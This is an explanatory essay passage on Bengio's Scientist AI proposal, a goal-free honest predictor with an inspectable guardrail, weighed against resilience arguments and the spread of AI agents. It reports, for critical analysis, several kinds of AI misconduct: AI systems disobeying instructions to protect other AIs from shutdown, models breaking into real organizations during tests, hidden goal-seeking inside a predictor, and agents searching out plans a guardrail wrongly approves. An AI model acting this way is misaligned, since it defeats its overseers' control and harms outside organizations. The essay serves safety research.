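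### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Engineers would train it on much the same text as a chatbot, but would first label most of that text as things people said. The predictor would then treat "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" as a fact to be explained. One possible explanation would be that the Earth is flat, and another could be that the writer belongs to a group with false beliefs.

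Suppose a manufacturer says that its valve never leaks, and the predictor initially gives this a 50% probability of being true. The predictor estimates that the manufacturer would certainly make the claim if it were true and would make it 80% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If an independent laboratory that approves 95% of good valves and 5% of bad ones then approves this valve, the probability rises to about 96%. A system that only imitated people might just repeat the manufacturer's claim.

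The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. For example, engineers couldn't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because they might select self-fulfilling forecasts. They could add the results to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. A business may find this rule hard to follow, because dropping versions that customers disliked would again select for pleasing answers, even if its engineers never did so during training.

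Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the odds of harm with and without the answer's release. If the probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about ten. A guardrail that allowed the odds to double at most would withhold it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

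probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion, the risk would be at most one in a million with a *C* of 1,000, and at most one in a thousand with a *C* of a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. These arguments are plausible, but the proof doesn't establish values for *R* or *C*.

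The argument also leaves out harm from a single mistake. A wrong prediction about whether a power line can carry more load could start a blackout without any coordinated deception.

Nobody has yet shown that the full design works. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling system must do but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. In July 2026, LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI, according to Be Giant's *How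 to keep AI in check?*

### Harmful users and wrong answers

People can still use a tool with no goals of its own to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave misuse out of their safety argument. Their guardrail could block some dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon, but it would have difficulty detecting harmful requests that look ordinary.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a criminal or works in marketing. If one such request in 10,000 led to fraud, and most of those criminals would manage without the model's help, an honest predictor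 would correctly estimate that answering adds very little risk. The guardrail would then release the email, but 100 million such requests would still lead to 10,000 frauds.

Tools also cause harm when people act on wrong answers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool took no action itself, and a person could check every warning. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" something doctors already knew.

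To address the problem of wrong answers, Bengio proposes that Scientist AI would also estimate how reliable its predictions are. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, he explained that it could decline to answer when its uncertainty was too high. This would help with unfamiliar questions, but would help less if the data were misleading in a way the system couldn't detect. Bengio and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognize every danger.

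Even correct answers can do damage when many people follow them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions Braess's paradox, in which better routes for individual drivers make traffic worse for everyone. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If the drivers split evenly, the journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

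Now suppose a new link lets drivers go straight from one narrow road to the other. A navigation app correctly identifies this as the faster route for each driver. Once everyone takes it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody can save time by switching back alone, because a wide road still takes 45 minutes. The app has no goals and gives each driver the best available route, but everyone's journey takes 15 minutes longer than before.

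### Turning tools into agents

By Karnofsky's definitions, a tool and an agent differ only in their last step, so a user can turn a tool into an agent by adding a program that carries out its recommendations. Bengio agreed in the interview that this is possible. Someone could ask an honest predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then have a program take the action with the highest probability.

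A planning tool might itself recommend being put in control. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan uses all available resources, including the AI. If a factory owner asks for the cheapest way to run the factory, the best answer may be to let the AI run it, even if the AI has no desire for control.

Competition also pushes firms to remove human approval. Branwen points out that as machines get faster, the person who has to approve their decisions accounts for a larger share of the delay. Suppose a program takes five seconds to choose a trade and a person takes another five to approve it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the trade still takes 5.5 seconds. Without the person, it would take half a second. The faster the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, and its competitors have the same incentive.

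Branwen also argues that agents will be better at learning, partly because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose researchers have 1,000 patients and ten drugs to compare. A fixed trial gives each drug to 100 patients. An adaptive trial might give each drug to 20 patients, drop the eight worst-performing drugs, and divide the remaining 800 patients between the other two. Each of those two would then have 420 patients, roughly halving the uncertainty about its effect compared with the fixed trial. YouTube made a similar change when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning.

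Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent learns when to do this. It is also only about capability, so a grid operator could accept it and still prefer a slightly less capable system that can't open any switches. Bengio and colleagues would keep some of the benefits of agency by putting choices, such as which experiment to run, in separate code that people can check.

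Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about competition. They observe that Waymo, known for safety, did better in self-driving cars than Cruise or Uber, which had worse safety records. They think poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be profitable. But they point out that competition did less to discourage harm in social media, where proving that a product caused a particular harm is much harder. A firm that removes human approval may therefore pay for a car crash but not for harm that nobody can trace to it.

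They also don't defend human approval of every decision, because they expect that people would start approving everything without checking, or that firms would lose business to less careful competitors. They prefer to give systems only the access they need, make their actions reversible, monitor them for unusual behaviour and have them stop automatically when something goes wrong. These measures work for agents as well as tools, and several would have helped at Knight Capital, which had a position limit that couldn't stop any orders.

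### Goals that nobody added

Another objection is that a system might start pursuing goals even if nobody turns it into an agent. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that language models first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals, and may reproduce those goals too. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing people. Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are only shorthand when applied to AI systems, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight.

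Bengio's evidence that imitation matters includes experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that rewards don't easily explain this, but that protecting others like oneself is very human. This is suggestive, but advanced models are trained with both imitation and rewards, so their behaviour can't show what imitation alone would have produced.

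Scientist AI is meant to avoid this problem by explaining what people say instead of imitating it. Training might still accidentally create a hidden goal-seeking process inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would have to give many coordinated wrong answers about safety, which the training penalizes. They also want the predictor to express its reasoning in statements people can check, but they accept that this isn't a complete solution, because a model might have internal knowledge it can't put into words.

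Predictions that affect their own outcomes create a different problem. Suppose customers will withdraw their money from a bank if the predictor gives it a high chance of failing, and leave it there otherwise. Forecasts of failure and survival would both come true, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the separate code, which would use criteria that people had written down and checked. Someone still has to decide that saving the bank is better, but other people can see that decision and object to it.

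### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important defences against both misuse and misaligned AI lie outside the model. Email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and operating systems can limit the damage if an employee opens it. They give the main responsibility for accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI, with safety regulation to fill the gaps that market forces leave. Their wider strategy is "resilience", the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whether it comes from an accident or an attack. The Ukrainian power companies showed resilience in 2015 when their staff restored the supply by hand.

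People who worry about narrow AI disagree about whether ordinary safeguards like these are enough. An optimist can argue that the danger of letting one AI system control a power grid is easy to foresee, and that people distrust AI enough to take precautions. But a criminal who uses AI to attack the grid or manipulate a market doesn't need the operator's trust. Safeguards can also fall short after a clear warning. US regulators introduced new trading rules after the 2010 flash crash, but on 24 August 2015 the prices of many investment funds again moved far from the value of the shares they held.

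In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can adopt AI faster than most organizations. They still prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They cite the history of software security, where programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Defenders use these programs too, and often have better access to the systems they are testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have done little about it, partly because resilience requires many different bodies to cooperate.

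Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for agents. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and argue that if it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important work. Anthropic's 2026 incidents support part of this, since the company investigated the behaviour and its newer models did better in a simulation of one incident. But the models broke into real organizations during tests that were supposed to come before wider use, so testing protects the public only if it is properly contained.

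*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and then speed up. This matters because resilience depends on having time to recover and learn from earlier failures. Resilience is a good strategy for blackouts and fraud, but a poor one for a disaster too large to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such a disaster caused by misaligned AI as speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero. Bengio thinks even a 1% chance of one would be unacceptable.

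### Is a tools-only path still open?

By 2026, the leading companies were deliberately building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they did so because users want agents, which makes building them good business. Bengio says developers routinely train advanced models to use software and complete tasks. Patriquin quotes a recent insurance paper that says the "rapid diffusion of agentic AI" has created a new problem for commercial insurers. This evidence doesn't show what share of AI use involves agents, but it does show that not everyone has agreed to build only tools.

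Bengio has changed his plans accordingly. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that after the guardrail, LawZero intends to turn Scientist AI into an agent with similar safety guarantees. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

Using a predictor as a guardrail for somebody else's agent is also harder than using it to answer questions. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000. If an agent considers 10,000 dangerous plans, about ten will pass, and a capable agent may find them. Bengio hopes to prevent this by having the predictor reject plans it can't judge reliably. That could work if the predictor is uncertain about those ten plans, but not if it is confidently wrong about them.

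Better tools could also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models good at planning could speed up the first powerful agents. It raises the possibility of developing agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that agents arrive while the tools are still weak. This would mean accepting more danger now to avoid a sudden increase later, which is hard to recommend while companies still struggle to contain the agents they have.

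A tools-only policy remains practical for individual organizations. A power company can buy a system that predicts faults and give it no way to operate switches, and a hospital can use a model that only suggests diagnoses. The policy would limit what their own systems could do if something went wrong. They would still have to check the answers, practise working without the system, and defend themselves against agents that other people run.
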